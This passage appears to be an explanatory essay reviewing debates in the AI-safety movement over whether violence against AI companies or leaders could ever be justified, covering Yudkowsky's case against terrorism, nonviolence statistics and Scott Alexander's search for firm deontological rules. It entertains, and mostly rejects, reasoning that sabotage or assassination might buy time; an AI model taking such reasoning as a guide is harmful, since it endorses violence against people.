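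He also answers critics who think anyone who truly expected extinction would turn violent. People in 1945 feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would end in nuclear war, he writes. They worked for international controls, because those might solve the problem, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines.

A reader objected that an attacker probably doesn't think the way the puppy comparison suggests. Nobody believes that puppies cause cancer, but Altman has some influence on AI, so an attacker may imagine that removing him would gain time. Another reader, defending peaceful local campaigns, argued that any delay could help, since a few extra months might be enough to pass a law or make a safety breakthrough. If that reasoning were applied to violence, violence might have some benefit, and Yudkowsky's argument would then depend on the backlash doing more harm than the delay did good.

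He says statistics show that non-violent movements are more successful. The evidence supports him, though less firmly than he implies. The best-known figures come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 percent of the non-violent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. But those campaigns mostly tried to overthrow governments or win territory, not to regulate an industry, and movements may turn violent because their situation is already hopeless.

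One commenter had reviewed research on protests, which is closer to the case of AI. He was 80 percent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 percent confident that peaceful ones do, but only 40 percent confident that violence backfires. He found no good direct evidence on movements that mix peaceful and violent protest. Other readers thought he was too confident, and one suspected that few researchers would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

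Some readers also disputed Yudkowsky's faith in the law. A commenter from Russia wrote that laws there are so broad that everyone breaks them, so nobody can avoid the state's violence by obeying. Another asked what should happen if technology companies' money keeps governments from acting. A third, focusing like Yudkowsky's essay on what would work, replied that people who can't win a fight in the legislature are even less likely to win one against the American and Chinese militaries.

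An argument of this kind restrains people only while they accept its factual claims. Someone who thinks he has found an exception no longer has a reason to hold back, and people tempted by violence are the most likely to believe they have found one. The argument also doesn't restrain people with other grievances. Yudkowsky himself notes that keeping a data center out of a state might keep electricity cheaper there, so a person angry about electricity bills could conclude that sabotage works.

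Readers asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it did work. He said no, and pointed to his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It argues that evolution has made people prone to believe sincerely that they should seize power for everyone's good, when doing so mostly benefits themselves. He concludes that people should follow certain rules even when breaking them seems to be for the best. This is close to a theory of noble cause corruption. It is also a stronger safeguard than the practical argument that terrorism doesn't work, because anyone who accepts it has grounds to distrust the reasoning that would lead them to make an exception. But he left it out of an essay meant partly for young people who might be tempted by terrorism, because he thought some readers would find a moral argument unconvincing, while the practical one would answer everyone.

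### Alexander's search for firm rules

In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander asks which rules should hold even when breaking them seems likely to do good. Philosophers call such rules deontological. His easiest example is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. A would-be assassin is probably wrong about the consequences. Even if he is right, far more people think they can predict the consequences than actually can, so everyone is safer if none of them acts on their predictions.

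Alexander then looks for a general principle that would explain this rule and others.

| Candidate principle | What it gets right | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Act only as you would want everyone to act | It forbids assassination | Ukraine would have to disband its army |
| Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works | Ukraine can keep its army | Bloggers could mislead their readers, since so many others do |
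| Don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless your enemies are already breaking the norm at your expense | It forbids misleading readers too | It doesn't settle how much you must be losing before you may break the norm |

He used the last principle to judge a dispute within the AI safety movement. Some activists think it is wrong to support any AI company, while some people who work with the companies worry that mass protest will attract dishonest or violent allies. He concluded that neither side was breaking a firm rule, but he noticed that his reasoning about the companies might also excuse someone who took a job as a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard.

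The principle is weakest when somebody has to decide whether a norm has already collapsed. Alexander admits that people eager to break a norm will look for signs that it no longer works. He doesn't think that several attempts to kill President Trump have ended the norm against assassination, but he expects some paranoid person to think they have. His only answer is that people should use common sense, which doesn't help with a paranoid person who lacks it.

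Alexander's principle also gives different answers depending on how an activist describes the norm. If the norm is "don't endanger other people's lives", an activist who fears extinction can say that AI companies broke it long ago. If it is "don't attack your opponents", the companies have kept it and he should too. The principle does not determine which description to use, and a person who wants to act will choose the one that permits it.

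A reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that such rules should depend on what people believe and intend. On this view, someone who joins an AI company breaks a rule against causing great harm only if they think the company is likely to cause it, and activists break a rule against extreme activism only if they mean to be extreme. This makes it harder to condemn people just for disagreeing about the facts, which would help a movement whose members disagree about nearly all of them. It would not excuse an assassin, who intends to kill whether or not he thinks killing is forbidden, but it might excuse an organizer who deliberately avoided learning what his angriest followers were planning.

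Some readers objected that firm rules are useful because people with different beliefs can all follow them. One wrote that "Thou shalt not kill" is easy to remember and enforce, but becomes less so once people start adding exceptions. The author replied that even this rule depends on intent, since driving sometimes kills people, yet hardly anyone thinks that driving a car breaks the rule. Both points have some force, but a simple rule is easier for colleagues to enforce. When Stop AI's members reported their founder, they only had to recognize that he was no longer willing to follow the norm against violence. They didn't have to work out whether his forecasts about AI were right or whether the norm still held.
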